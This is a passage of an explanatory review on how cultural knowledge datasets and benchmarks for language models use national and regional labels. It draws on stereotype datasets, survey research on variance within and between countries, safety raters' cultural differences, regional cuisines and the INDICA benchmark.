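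SeeGULL's annotators could reject a pair as factual, as with "Irish" and "Ireland", but many pairs are less clear-cut. For example, an encyclopaedia article on Nepal could mention mountaineers, and one on Portugal could mention seafarers. None of the three annotators in South Asia considered "Nepalese" and "mountaineers" a stereotype, but two of three annotators in North America with South Asian roots did. "Portuguese" and "seafarer" was included because annotators in Europe considered it a stereotype.

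Removing offensive content does not separate cultural knowledge from stereotypes. Shi and colleagues filtered CultureBank for insults. Their filter would probably catch SeeGULL's pairing of Indians with smelling of curry but let through its pairing of Greeks with pride. Raters judged the Greek pairing inoffensive, but all six annotators who saw it recognised it as a stereotype.

*SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to 20 languages and collected 25,861 stereotypes. One is that people from the Mexican state of Oaxaca are Indigenous. All three annotators in Mexico recognised it as a stereotype, and raters found it somewhat offensive on average. Oaxaca has a large Indigenous population, so a dataset of regional facts could contain the same association, ideally with the percentage of residents who are Indigenous.

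Groups with narrower labels can be stereotyped too. More than 10,000 of the stereotypes in the multilingual dataset concern regional groups, such as Corsicans or people from Nairobi. Whether annotators recognise a stereotype also depends on where they live. All three annotators in Mexico recognised the stereotype linking Guatemalans with being Indigenous, but none of the three in Spain did, although both groups worked in Spanish.

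A model can gain a point on one test for the same kind of association that counts against it on another. In a test by Bhutani and colleagues, the model reads about an "orderly" person and chooses among four nationalities, one of them Japanese, or answers that it is unsure. Choosing "Japanese" counts as endorsing a stereotype. A multiple-choice question in BLEnD names the country, and the model gets the point for choosing the answer most associated with that country. The two scoring rules are compatible because knowing what is common in a country does not justify guessing a stranger's nationality from one trait. None of these papers counts how many associations SeeGULL shares with a dataset of cultural knowledge.

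These audits examine what datasets contain and don't measure what models learn from them. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they examined how researchers build benchmarks and did not assess the effects on products. A doubtful gold answer in ACVA can lower a model's score, but it changes the model only if a developer trains on the answer or uses the score to choose between versions. A model fine-tuned on CultureBank was pre-trained on far more text about the same countries, and that text may reinforce or counteract an entry.

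## How much people differ within and between countries

Better data collection could fix many of the faults found in these audits, but it would not help if the people of a country had little in common. Psychologists and management researchers have studied how much they share since the 1980s, mostly with surveys of values. On most questions, differences between people in the same country account for far more of the variation than differences between national averages. Some researchers conclude that country is a poor proxy for culture, while others still consider it the best unit available.

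### Splitting the variation into two parts

Suppose people in several countries rate the importance of obedience from 0 to 100. The variance of their answers is the average squared distance from the overall mean, and it divides exactly into two parts. The between-country part reflects how far each country's average lies from the overall mean, and the within-country part reflects how far people's answers lie from their own country's average. The share that lies between countries is:

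between-country share = between-country variance ÷ (between-country variance + within-country variance)

Researchers usually use a statistic called the intraclass correlation to estimate what share of the variation in people's answers is between countries. It is 0 if all countries have the same average, and 1 if countries differ but everyone within a country gives the same answer.

In an invented example, two countries have equal populations and average ratings of 45 and 55. Ratings within each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Each average lies 5 points from the overall mean of 50, so the between-country variance is 5², or 25. The within-country variance is 10², or 100. Differences between the countries therefore account for 25 ÷ 125, or 20 percent, of the total variance.

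A newspaper could fairly report that people in the second country value obedience more, but 31 percent of people in the first country rate it above 50, and 16 percent rate it above the second country's average. If we pick one person at random from each country, the person from the first country will value obedience more about 24 percent of the time. The table shows how these percentages change with the between-country share when the standard deviation stays at 10.

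| Between-country share | Gap between the two averages | Chance that a random person from the higher country gives the higher rating | Chance of guessing a person's country correctly from the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 points | 63% | 59% |
| 20% | 10 points | 76% | 69% |
| 50% | 20 points | 92% | 84% |

The share measures how much nationality helps to predict an answer, not how many people a label misdescribes. If nearly everyone in every country says that family is important, the share is low, but "people here value family" is true almost everywhere. The share is also low if half of each country favours strict obedience and half opposes it, and any single label is then wrong for half the population.

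### Hofstede's scores and their critics

Much of this research began with Geert Hofstede's 1980 book *Culture's Consequences*, which drew on a survey of IBM employees. Hofstede scored countries on four dimensions: power distance (how far people accept inequality of power), individualism, masculinity (how far competition and success take priority over care and quality of life) and uncertainty avoidance. BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* gives the definition behind the scores, in which culture is "the collective programming of the mind" that sets one group of people, in this case a nation, apart from others.

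Hofstede's country scores were free and easy to use, so researchers began to assign them to individuals. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, quote one study that identified managers' cultural background by their passports. Yet Hofstede had acknowledged that country accounted for only 4.2 percent of the variance in the survey responses. Gerhart and Fang later reanalysed the same data and put the figure at 1 to 7 percent. Hofstede stressed to critics that the model was suitable only for comparing nations.

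In *Fashion Founded on a Flaw*, McSweeney (2013) argues that descriptions of people, firms or groups of consumers are invalid if they rest on national culture scores. Inferring the traits of individuals from those of their group is known as the ecological fallacy. McSweeney also faults users of the scores for ignoring other causes of behaviour, including non-national cultures and non-cultural factors.

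Hofstede's scores have problems even as descriptions of nations. Michael Minkov, who co-wrote a book with Hofstede, admits in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (2017) that the model "rests partly on faith" and that nobody has fully replicated it.

### What later surveys found

Hofstede's respondents all worked for one company, so later studies used broader samples. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three datasets, each of which measured values differently. One covered almost 42,000 students and teachers in 67 countries. The other two were representative samples of about 42,000 people in 19 European countries and 85,000 people in 62 countries.

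All three datasets showed more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity values seemed like good candidates for a culture shared within a country but not across countries. Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out that these results arose because people judge themselves against their compatriots or use rating scales differently. They conclude that the results refute strong claims that culture determines values.

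Taras and colleagues instead combined 558 earlier studies that had used Hofstede's dimensions or close equivalents. They merged countries with little data into regions, which left 32 countries and regions. Depending on the dimension, 16 to 21 percent of the variance was between these, and 79 to 84 percent was within them.

These figures are based on the averages of whole samples, such as a class of students or a group of managers, so they leave out differences among the people within each sample. Including those differences would normally lower the between-country share, as the much smaller figures from Hofstede's own survey suggest. On the other hand, the samples differed in occupation, age and year of study, which may have made countries look more internally varied than representative samples would.

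Taras and colleagues also tried other ways of grouping the samples. Seven occupational categories accounted for about half of the variance in power distance, far more than country did. For masculinity, country accounted for 18.5 percent and occupation for 12.8 percent. Age and gender were poor groupings on every dimension. Economic freedom, corruption and unemployment often worked well, but these are largely features of countries, so grouping samples by them partly groups countries by type. Occupation and social class cut across borders, so the evidence that they rival nationality is more informative. In the paper's example, a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away.

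### The defence of nations

In *On "Nationology"*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) reply that culture is by definition collective, so the differences between individuals that such studies measure are weak evidence about it. They compare a nation to a gravitational field, which pulls people towards a central tendency without making them all the same.

Welzel (2021), in *Nationology*, summarises the evidence from the World Values Survey. Once researchers had averaged individuals' answers by town or region, nations accounted for most of the remaining variation. Groups within five large countries also clustered distinctly by nation. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, and various demographic categories, added a negligible amount to what nations already explained. Welzel is a vice-president of the association that runs the survey, but the dispute is more about whether to average the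 data first than about the data itself.

Averaging can greatly increase the between-country share of variance, as the two invented countries show. Suppose that of the within-country variance of 100, 2 comes from differences between towns and 98 from differences between people in the same town. If a survey averages the answers of 98 people in each town, most of the differences between them cancel out, leaving a variance of about 1. The town averages then have a variance of 25 between countries, 2 between towns and 1 from chance. The between-country share has risen from 20 to 89 percent with the same individual answers.

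Akaliyski and colleagues got this result because towns and regions of one country tend to have similar averages on the values they studied; averaging alone does not guarantee it. If differences between towns accounted for 30 of the 100 instead of 2, the between-country share of the town averages would be only about 45 percent. This similarity may also explain why Taras and colleagues found a much lower share even though they too used averages. A town contains students, clerks and managers, whose differences largely cancel out, while many of the samples in the 558 studies came from a single occupation.

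Countries with colonial borders are a harder test of whether national culture is a meaningful concept. Taras and colleagues give the example of Nigeria, which the British created in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. Van Pinxteren reports that Minkov and Hofstede analysed regions of seven sub-Saharan countries in 2012 and argued that the concept is meaningful there too. Van Pinxteren re-examined the question and points out that cultural diversity in Africa need not follow those borders, but that decades of nation building must have had some effect.

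Demographic differences can matter more when researchers study individuals. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared Europeans' survey answers with those of language models and found that a person's country explained about as much of the match as 15 socio-demographic variables together.

### What each finding justifies

Both sides can be right because they answer different questions. In *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), including Akaliyski and Welzel, distinguish two research traditions. One studies how culture shapes individual minds, and the other, which Hofstede pioneered, studies differences between societies. Minkov and colleagues think confusing the two is holding the field back.

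A national average can be very stable even when it is a poor guide to any one person. If pollsters surveyed 1,200 people in each of the two invented countries, and repeated the survey many times, the gap between the averages would nearly always be between 9 and 11 points. A government could use that gap to predict which country would support stricter school discipline more, provided the rating is linked to such support. Benchmark designers could also ask a model for the two averages and check its answer against the survey.

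Someone predicting one person's answer from only the overall mean of 50 will typically be off by about 11 points. Knowing the person's country reduces this error to 10. That improvement is enough to justify using the national average as a first guess, but only until the person says something that contradicts it.

Combining many questions makes countries easier to tell apart. With ten unrelated questions, each showing the same ten-point gap, a statistician could guess which of the two countries a person came from with about 94 percent accuracy, up from 69 percent with one question. Real survey answers are related to one another, so the gain would be smaller. Nationality would still predict each answer as poorly as before. An app that knows a user's country has this problem, because it has to predict the user's answers from the country.

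Neither side offers much support for replacing national labels with regional ones to describe values. Akaliyski and colleagues find that regions mostly resemble the rest of their nation. Taras and colleagues call regional averages a refinement but object that people within a region still differ widely. A dataset that changed "Indian" to "Punjabi" would therefore still over-generalise, though about fewer people.

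### Values, laws and habits

Taras and colleagues limit their conclusion to values. They say that the similarity between the two lawyers would not extend to language, food tastes or traditions, and that country may even be the best proxy for customs and artefacts. They did not test this, but it is easy to see why it would hold for some practices. If everyone in one country drives on the left and everyone in another drives on the right, 100 percent of the variation is between countries.

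Laws vary least within a country, because a national law applies to every resident, including those who dislike it. "Banks in France close on 14 July" is a sound entry under a country label, whereas "French people watch fireworks on 14 July" describes a habit that many people do not share. Even legal facts can need a narrower label in federal countries, where states may set their own holidays. For language, a national label identifies the main one well in Japan but not in India.

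Food often falls in between. In the invented country with three staple foods, rice is the staple for 45 percent of people, compared with 5 percent in a neighbouring country. If the two populations are the same size, the between-country share is about 21 percent, the same as the highest figure in the meta-analysis of values. But everyone in the invented country eats their own region's staple, so you can predict a person's staple exactly from their region, which is rarely possible for a value.

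Attitudes also differ in how much they vary by country. In *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) calculated the share of variation in answers that lies between countries, for questions across the whole World Values Survey. Twenty judges sorted the questions into topics. The main results cover almost 88,000 people in 59 countries.

| Topic | Average between-country share |
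|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

The importance of family hardly varied between countries. The ranking of topics stayed much the same when Palikot and colleagues grouped people by town, region or broad cultural zone instead of country. Even for sexuality, more than two-thirds of the variance lay within countries. A national label is therefore more informative on an entry about attitudes to premarital sex than on one about attitudes to technology, but many citizens will disagree with either entry.

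### People who judge whether content is safe

AI developers rely on human value judgements when they pay raters to decide whether a chatbot's reply or a generated image is harmful. If raters from different places judge differently, a model trained on one group's views may offend another. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from.

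The team assigned raters to cultural zones, which are groups of countries with similar values and histories. The zones come from a map by Inglehart and Welzel based on the World Values Survey, and they need not follow geography: the Philippines belongs to the Latin American zone. For each dataset, the team fitted a multilevel model, a statistical model that separates several sources of variation at once. In its simplest form, it is:

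rating = overall average + effect of the rater's zone + rater's own tendency + item's own tendency + unexplained remainder

Some raters are stricter than others about everything they see, and the model includes a term for each rater's own tendency. If zones explain why some raters are stricter, adding zones to the model should reduce the variance of this term. Adding them reduced it by about 5 percent on average, roughly as much as adding age, gender and ethnicity together did. In six of the eight datasets, zones improved the predictions even after the model had accounted for demographics.

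The average depends heavily on one dataset, CulturalFrames, where the reduction was 18 percent. In that dataset, raters from each culture saw their own set of images, so differences between the images may explain part of the effect. Without CulturalFrames, the average reduction is about 3 percent. Where a rater comes from therefore has a detectable effect, but nearly all the differences in strictness remain among raters from the same zone.

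Even when the average effect is small, people can disagree sharply about particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider unsafe. About 10 percent of items in most datasets qualified. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from more traditional countries in one quadrant found it offensive, but none of the eight from secular countries in another did. Another item praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality. Both examples concern religion or sexuality, the topics on which countries differed most in the World Values Survey.

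The 10 percent figure is a rough estimate. A quadrant needed only three ratings to count, and two "unsafe" votes out of three could flag an item, so some of the apparent cultural disagreements may be due to chance. A stricter threshold that rules out such cases lowers the figure to about 3 percent.

Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from all four quadrants and from different demographic groups. If raters have not described their own culture or values, the team would use the country where they were born or have lived longest, or a finer regional label if one is available. They call the country a "necessary pragmatic starting point" but warn that it can hide safety problems that appear only at the regional level.

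## Regional cuisines as a test of the national label

Taras and colleagues thought that country might be the best proxy for customs such as food tastes, although they tested only values. Food is a good way to check this because recipes list their ingredients and many websites sort recipes by region. Researchers can measure how much the cooking of two provinces differs, and whether people or language models can tell the two cuisines apart.

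### What "Chinese food" and "Indian food" cover

Hotpot, a simmering pot in which diners cook their own food at the table, is one of the most popular dishes in China. *FoodieQA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes several regional versions. Beijing is famous for mutton in a copper pot. Guangdong province has a hotpot based on rice porridge, while Chaoshan, on the province's coast, prefers beef. Cooks in Sichuan and Chongqing season the broth with chillies and Sichuan peppercorns, which numb the mouth. "Chinese people eat hotpot" is true of all these places, but a recipe app that has to suggest one version can't use it to choose.

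Staples and techniques differ too. Southerners mostly eat rice, while many northerners eat wheat as noodles, steamed buns or dumplings. Cantonese cooks often steam fish and season it lightly. Shandong, on the northern coast, is known for seafood, scallions and clear stocks, and the north-east, which has long winters, is known for stews and pickled cabbage.

In India, the cooking fat can suggest which region a dish comes from. Bengali cooks traditionally use mustard oil and Keralan cooks coconut oil, while ghee (clarified butter) is common in Punjab. Dishes with the same main ingredient can also differ. Open's *From An Imperial To A National Cuisine* gives the example of dal and sambar, which both contain lentils but taste markedly different because of their other ingredients.

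All these descriptions are generic sentences with exceptions, such as the many people in Beijing who eat rice. But the descriptions are more accurate than a national label, which may stand for only one region. According to the jacket of Banerji's *Eating India*, the "Indian" dishes American diners encounter usually come from Punjab. A dataset compiled from American menus would have the same bias.

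### How cookbooks helped to create a national cuisine

The food historian Rachel Laudan, cited in Open, dates national cuisines to the last 200 years, and often to the last 50. *How to Make a National Cuisine* (Appadurai, 1988) examines the part that cookbooks played in India, mainly English-language books for the urban middle class. Specialists often use cookbooks to try to "standardize the regime of the kitchen" and publicise particular traditions. The paper's bibliography includes general titles such as *Indian Cookery* and regional ones such as *100 Easy-to-Make Gujarati Dishes* and *Delicious Bengali Dishes*.

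National and regional cuisines developed partly together, as authors presented the food of one region to readers in another. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *Exploring Indian Culture through Food*, people have classified India's many local and caste-based ways of cooking as "regional" only since independence in 1947. A dataset builder who replaces "Indian" with "Gujarati" is still using a category that authors and publishers helped to define.

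Regional cookbook writers did not represent everyone in their regions. Sarkar (2025), in *Gender and Caste in India's Early Vernacular Cookbooks*, argues that early cookbooks in Indian languages helped to equate national cuisine with the ideology of dominant Hindu castes. Regional cookbooks usually came from elites such as Brahmins and Parsis, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New generation of cooks lifts lid on India's diverse cuisine*. In 2009 a women's studies centre in Pune published a book on the cooking of Dalits, whom higher castes long treated as untouchable. It includes *rakti*, goat's blood cooked with onions and chillies. The dish arose because people could not get expensive produce. A dataset built from the older regional books would probably omit *rakti*, however small the regions it used as labels.

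### Distance, climate and copying

In *Geography and similarity of regional cuisines in China*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2013) measured regional differences using recipes from Meishijie, a website that assigns each recipe to one of 20 cuisines. They downloaded all its recipes in April 2012. After merging synonyms and removing incomplete entries, they were left with 8,498 recipes and 2,911 ingredients.

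Nearly every cuisine uses salt, so a plain count of shared ingredients would make all of them look alike. Zhu and colleagues therefore gave each ingredient a score in each cuisine:

score = (uses of the ingredient in the cuisine ÷ all ingredient uses in the cuisine) × log(all ingredient uses in the dataset ÷ uses of the ingredient in the dataset)

The first part measures how prominent the ingredient is locally. The logarithm gives rarer ingredients more weight, so one that makes up 0.1 percent of all uses gets three times the weight of one that makes up 10 percent. The similarity of two cuisines is the correlation between their lists of scores. Zhu and colleagues then checked whether similarity falls as the distance between two regions or the difference in their average annual temperatures grows.

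| Factor | Correlation with similarity | Without two unusual cuisines | All cuisines, holding the other factor constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | −0.29 | −0.39 | −0.28 |
| Temperature difference | −0.13 | −0.22 | +0.12 |

Cuisines from places with similar temperatures are slightly more alike, but this seems to be because such places tend to be close together. The expected relationship disappears when distance is held constant. Zhu and colleagues conclude that geographical closeness matters more than climate, but they measured climate only by temperature, and rainfall also affects where farmers can grow rice. Distance doesn't explain much either, since a correlation of −0.29 accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in similarity, and −0.39 for about 15 percent.

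The two unusual cuisines are that of Hong Kong and that of Yunnan and Guizhou, two south-western provinces that the website groups together. Zhu and colleagues point to Hong Kong's long period under foreign rule and to the ethnic minorities of the south-west. Small samples may also have contributed, since the website had only 151 recipes for Hong Kong and 79 for Yunnan and Guizhou.

To explain the effect of distance, the team simulated cooks who copy from their neighbours. Each cuisine starts with one random recipe of ten ingredients. Every ingredient has a random "fitness" value, which stands for qualities such as flavour, cost and availability. The program repeatedly picks a cuisine, favouring those with more recipes, and adds a recipe to it. The new recipe is a random set of ingredients in 15 percent of cases and is copied from elsewhere in the other 85 percent. After copying a recipe,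 the program twice compares a random ingredient in the copy with one from a shared pool, and swaps them if the one from the pool is fitter. New ingredients join the pool over time.

The choice of cuisine to copy from depends on how many steps away it is on the map, where adjacent cuisines are one step apart:

chance of copying from a cuisine ∝ (1 + number of steps)^−5

An adjacent cuisine is therefore about 7.6 times as likely to be the source as one two steps away. Similarity falls with distance in both the simulation and the recipes, although the real cuisines vary more. Zhu and colleagues chose settings that made the results resemble the data, so the simulation shows that copying is a plausible explanation but doesn't rule out others, such as nearby farmers growing the same crops.

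If cooks copy their neighbours, neighbouring cuisines should be similar, and the similarity may extend across national borders. Laufer, Flöck and colleagues (2014), in *Mining cross-cultural relations from Wikipedia*, found signs of this in Europe. They compared 31 cuisines by the pages linked from each cuisine's Wikipedia article in its own language. On average, a cuisine was about 1.5 times as similar to those of neighbouring countries as to the rest. The figure ranged from 1.1 for Hungarian cooking to 2.0 for Latvian. The study compared encyclopaedia articles, which may differ from what people cook at home.

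Language models may miss such connections between countries. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), from an AI university in Abu Dhabi, summarises a test of eight models on 170 countries. All eight treated food as specific to each country, like currency, with no shared ingredients or habits. The 80 people whose rankings served as the standard also considered national dishes specific to each country, but they expected convenience foods to be similar everywhere. The models' error may therefore depend on the kind of food in question.

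### One dish, two starches

Recipe websites record what their users upload, and many cuisines have little presence online. In *The Human Labour of Data Work*, Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025) describe how volunteers built World Wide Dishes, a dataset of 765 dishes from 106 countries. Contributors often phoned mothers and grandmothers for details they couldn't find on the internet. The form had separate fields for country, region and cultural group, as well as for ingredients, utensils and the time of day when people eat the dish.

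One organiser recalled that cooks in one region of a country used cassava, and cooks in another used mielie meal (ground maize), in what could be the same dish. This is a single recollection, and Hall and colleagues name neither the dish nor the country, but such variation is a practical problem for any dataset that allows only one ingredient list per dish.

If the ingredient list gives only cassava, it is wrong for the region that uses maize. If it gives both, a model that writes recipes from the entry may combine them in one dish, which neither region does. "Starch" would be correct for both regions but too vague to cook from. The dataset builder could instead keep two lists under one name, each with its region, but would then have to find someone who knows each version. Data cleaning can also undo that work. Hall and colleagues removed duplicate entries within countries, and two regional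 versions of a dish can easily look like duplicates.

Datasets can also merge different dishes across borders. Hall and colleagues criticise another large dataset for linking a single dish called "pottage" to eight African countries, each of which makes its own version with different ingredients. But some dishes do belong to more than one place. World Wide Dishes contains 101 of these, and its team chose not to decide who owned them.

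Including a region field in a dataset does not guarantee that it covers every region. One organiser noticed that the Hausa, one of Nigeria's three largest ethnic groups, were under-represented, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to share the form. The project's leaderboard listed 85 dishes from four contributors for Algeria and 33 dishes from one contributor for the Philippines. Using those 33 dishes as a sample of Filipino food would mean relying on one person's knowledge.

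### What people and models know about regional dishes

Li and colleagues built FoodieQA to test knowledge of 14 Chinese regional cuisines. They asked people in China for food photographs that had never been online, so that no model could have been trained on them, and kept 389. Eight native speakers of Chinese, all co-authors of the paper, wrote or checked the questions, which had four options each. One type of question shows four photographs and asks, for example, which dish is the spiciest. Another shows one photograph and might ask which region the dish comes from. The third gives only the dish's name and asks about its flavour, cooking method or cuisine.

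The annotators answered questions they had not written. They scored 56 percent on the text questions overall and 86 percent on the 307 about food they knew. That implies about 33 percent on the other 398, where they were told to guess and chance would give 25 percent. Being Chinese evidently helped them little with dishes from unfamiliar regions. A benchmark team that recruits annotators by nationality, as CulturalBench did, could therefore collect many guesses about regional food.

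FoodieQA tested models from 2024 or earlier, which are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, came close to the human scores on questions with photographs. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, the best scored only 51 percent on the questions with four photographs. On the text questions, a small open-weight model, Qwen2-7B, scored higher than the annotators, perhaps because its training data included the kind of web pages they had consulted when describing the dishes.

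*CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 587 dishes from MeishiChina, another Chinese recipe website. The 200 Chinese dishes have regional labels, while the 387 foreign ones are labelled only by country. The models had to match photographs of a finished dish, or of its cooking steps, with names, ingredients, instructions or cuisines. Twelve models scored between 79 and 97 percent on a four-choice version and between 64 and 81 percent on a yes-or-no version. People scored 87 percent on a sample of 350 questions.

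Zeng and colleagues call the drop between the two versions a "knowledge-application gap", because a model can pick the right answer from a list yet fail to judge a single claim. But four of the ten yes-or-no tasks test cuisine labels, such as whether two dishes belong to the same cuisine, and the four-choice version has no such questions. Part of the gap may therefore arise because cuisine labels are hard.

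In a separate test of only those labels, models saw a photograph and chose which of four Chinese regional cuisines the dish belonged to. The test covered 189 dishes, each shown once as a finished dish and once as cooking steps. Eight models scored between 38 and 56 percent, and a version of GPT-5 set to reason for longer scored 57 percent.

Five human judges, four of them with a background in particular regional cuisines, answered 100 of these questions. They scored between 55 and 65 percent. When Zeng and colleagues took the judges' most common answer to each question, the score rose to 69 percent.

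| Test | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| FoodieQA, four photographs | 92% | 86% |
| FoodieQA, one photograph | 74% (82% on familiar food) | 73% |
| FoodieQA, text only | 56% (86% on familiar food) | Above 56% |
| CulturalMenuBench, yes or no | 87% | 81% |
| CulturalMenuBench, regional cuisine | 61% on average, 69% by vote | 57% |

Zeng and colleagues compare the models with the combined vote of the human judges and conclude that models cannot apply what they know about culture. This comparison favours the judges, because their answers were pooled while each model answered alone. The average judge scored only about four points higher than the best model, and one person's score on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Naming a regional cuisine from a photograph is also difficult for people who know Chinese food.

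Given only the name of the dish, three of the models scored between 67 and 70 percent, which was 7 to 18 points higher than with the photograph of the finished dish. They had evidently learned which names go with which regions, but a model can know this without knowing how the cooking differs.

The overall scores mostly reflect a few cuisines. Shandong has 32 dishes, Guangdong 28, Sichuan 21 and Hunan 19, which make up more than half of the 189. Henan, Jiangxi and Taiwan have four each. Xinjiang has a single dish in the full dataset and does not appear in the regional test. The models averaged 78 percent on Sichuan dishes, whose red chilli oil shows up well in photographs, but only 30 percent on Shandong dishes and 19 percent on Anhui dishes, though there are just seven from Anhui.

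Zeng and colleagues also report that the models' wrong answers were no more likely than random guesses to come from a related cuisine, which they take as evidence that the models rely on appearance. They put the rate for random guessing at 18 percent, but they also say they gave each question at least one wrong option from a related cuisine where possible. If most questions had one, that rate would be much higher, so this part of the diagnosis is doubtful.

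A small trial with 50 dishes from an Italian website showed a similar pattern. Four models recognised at least 92 percent of the dishes but identified the region for only 56 to 80 percent. GPT-5.1 identified the region for 80 percent of the Italian dishes, compared with 49 percent of Chinese ones. Regional labels may therefore work better for some countries than for others, although 50 dishes are too few to show by how much.

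### Where one regional cuisine ends

The judges' low scores have at least two possible causes. A photograph doesn't convey taste or smell, which may be what sets a dish apart. The cuisines may also overlap, so that a dish could reasonably go under more than one label. Zeng and colleagues chose dishes widely recognised as typical of their cuisine, so ordinary home cooking would probably be harder to label.

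Experts don't agree on how many Chinese cuisines there are. A traditional list has eight major ones, FoodieQA uses 14, Zhu and colleagues used 20, and CulturalMenuBench has 22 labels for its Chinese dishes. CulturalMenuBench labels Huaiyang and Jiangsu cooking separately, although Huaiyang is part of the Jiangsu tradition. The 20 cuisines on Meishijie include *qingzhen*, or halal food. Zhu and colleagues treat this religious category as a regional one by placing it in Xinjiang, even though Muslims cook halal food throughout China.

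A regional label is still useful. If a recipe app's only information about a user is the label "Chinese", there is little basis for recommending a numbing chilli broth over a mild porridge, and the label "Sichuan" provides one. But the recommendation would still be a guess, because many people in Sichuan cook other things and many people elsewhere love Sichuan food. A dataset could reduce the error by recording where people make a dish and how the versions differ, without assigning each dish to a single region.

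Food may vary more within a country than other parts of life do. Crops depend on local soil and weather, and restaurants and tourist boards have reason to advertise regional specialities. Laws and currencies are the same nationwide, and Akaliyski and colleagues found that regions mostly resemble the rest of their nation in values. Zeng and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to history, social customs or the arts.

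In other respects, food may understate the differences within a country. Someone can eat Cantonese food at lunch and Sichuan food at dinner, but few people practise two religions, so religious groups may be more separate than cuisines. Ingredient lists also leave out who may eat with whom, which matters a lot where caste governs meals. Laufer and colleagues found that European language communities with similar food cultures tended to share values as well, but they did not compare regions within one country. To learn how typical food is of other cultural differences, researchers need to ask about several parts of life in the same regions, as the Indian benchmark INDICA does for topics that include food.

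## Tests of what models know about regions

For INDICA, people in five parts of India answered the same questions about food, gifts, school, money and traffic. Other teams have tested what models know about the regions of Indonesia and France, and about different Chinese-speaking places. Models often did better on some regions than on others. When an INDICA question didn't name a region, the models tended to answer with the customs of particular regions.

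### How 25 people came to represent India

In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) divided India into North, South, East, West and Central regions. They took eight areas of everyday life from the Outline of Cultural Materials, a classification that anthropologists use to organise descriptions of societies. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4 to propose topics and draft questions from examples they had written, then selected and edited the results to produce 611 questions.

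Five people from each region, recruited through Prolific, answered all the questions in their own words. Each had spent more than half their life in the region. Every question began "In your region", so participants reported on their region rather than on India or their own household. Each participant filled in 41 forms, which took 20 to 67 minutes each, or between 14 and 46 hours in total.

A region received a gold answer only if at least four of its five participants gave equivalent answers. GPT-4o first judged whether answers were equivalent, and two people then checked every case. The team dropped the 96 questions on which no region reached the threshold, which left 515 questions with a total of 1,630 regional gold answers.

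One question was "What is the most common gift given to new parents?" The gold answer was jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, clothes in the East and West, and jewellery and sweets in Central India. Madhusudan and colleagues counted two regions as agreeing only if their answers described exactly the same practice, so only East and West agreed on this question. Bangles are jewellery, so a more lenient reader might conclude that three regions give jewellery and two give clothes.

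### What 39 percent agreement means

All five regions had a gold answer for 132 questions, and the answers matched on 52 of them (39.4 percent). Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that cultural commonsense in India is "predominantly regional, not national". The percentage is correct, but it supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to.

One region with a different answer is enough to prevent agreement among all five. When the team compared regions two at a time, each pair agreed on 60 to 68 percent of the questions for which both had a gold answer. North and Central India agreed most often, and South and East India least often.

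The result also depends on how strictly one matches answers. The team told GPT-4o to count regions as agreeing if their answers shared at least one element, and it found that all five regions agreed on 75 of 106 questions, or 71 percent. The human checkers did not accept partial overlaps, so "silk" and "silk and cotton" would be different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations. They reduced the count to 49, or 46 percent. Some of the 26 changes may have corrected mistakes by GPT-4o, but others probably reflect the stricter rule.

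People within a region often disagreed too. In 47 percent of the 3,055 combinations of question and region (611 questions, five regions), fewer than four of the five participants gave the same answer. A dataset builder who replaced "Indian" with "South Indian" would often still have no single answer to record.

The published agreement rates for each area of life are much lower than 39.4 percent, at 6.0 percent for food and 1.8 percent for festivals. They use a different base. Multiplying each rate by the number of questions in its area gives whole numbers that add up to the same 52 questions:

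| Area of life | Questions | All five regions agree | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and transport | 53 | 12 | 22.6% |
| Education | 58 | 8 | 13.8% |
| Clothing and adornment | 59 | 8 | 13.6% |
| Communication | 47 | 6 | 12.8% |
| Interpersonal relations | 86 | 9 | 10.5% |
| Finance | 53 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Food | 50 | 3 | 6.0% |
| Festivals and rituals | 109 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Total | 515 | 52 | 10.1% |

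In these rates, a question counts as lacking agreement even if one region had no gold answer, so they mix differences between regions with differences within them. The paper does not break down the 132 questions by area. If food had its proportional share, about 13 food questions would have had an answer from every region, and the three with agreement would be 23 percent of those. Food would still be below average, but by much less than in the published figure.

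Five people are also very few to represent a region. South India alone includes five large states, so at best each state had one participant. With so few people, chance can create regional differences where none exist. Suppose that in every region 70 percent of people would name clothes as the usual gift and 30 percent would name jewellery. All five regions would rarely reach the threshold on such a question, but when they did, at least one region would have a different gold answer from the others about a quarter of the time.

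The same five people answered every question for their region, so an unusual group would affect the whole benchmark. East India had gold answers for only 54 percent of the 515 questions, compared with 69 percent for West India. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the East is more diverse internally, but its five respondents may also happen to have come from more varied backgrounds. The team acknowledges that Prolific may favour Indians who speak English and use the internet a lot, and that customs also differ by religion, caste and gender, and between town and country.

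### When the question names the region

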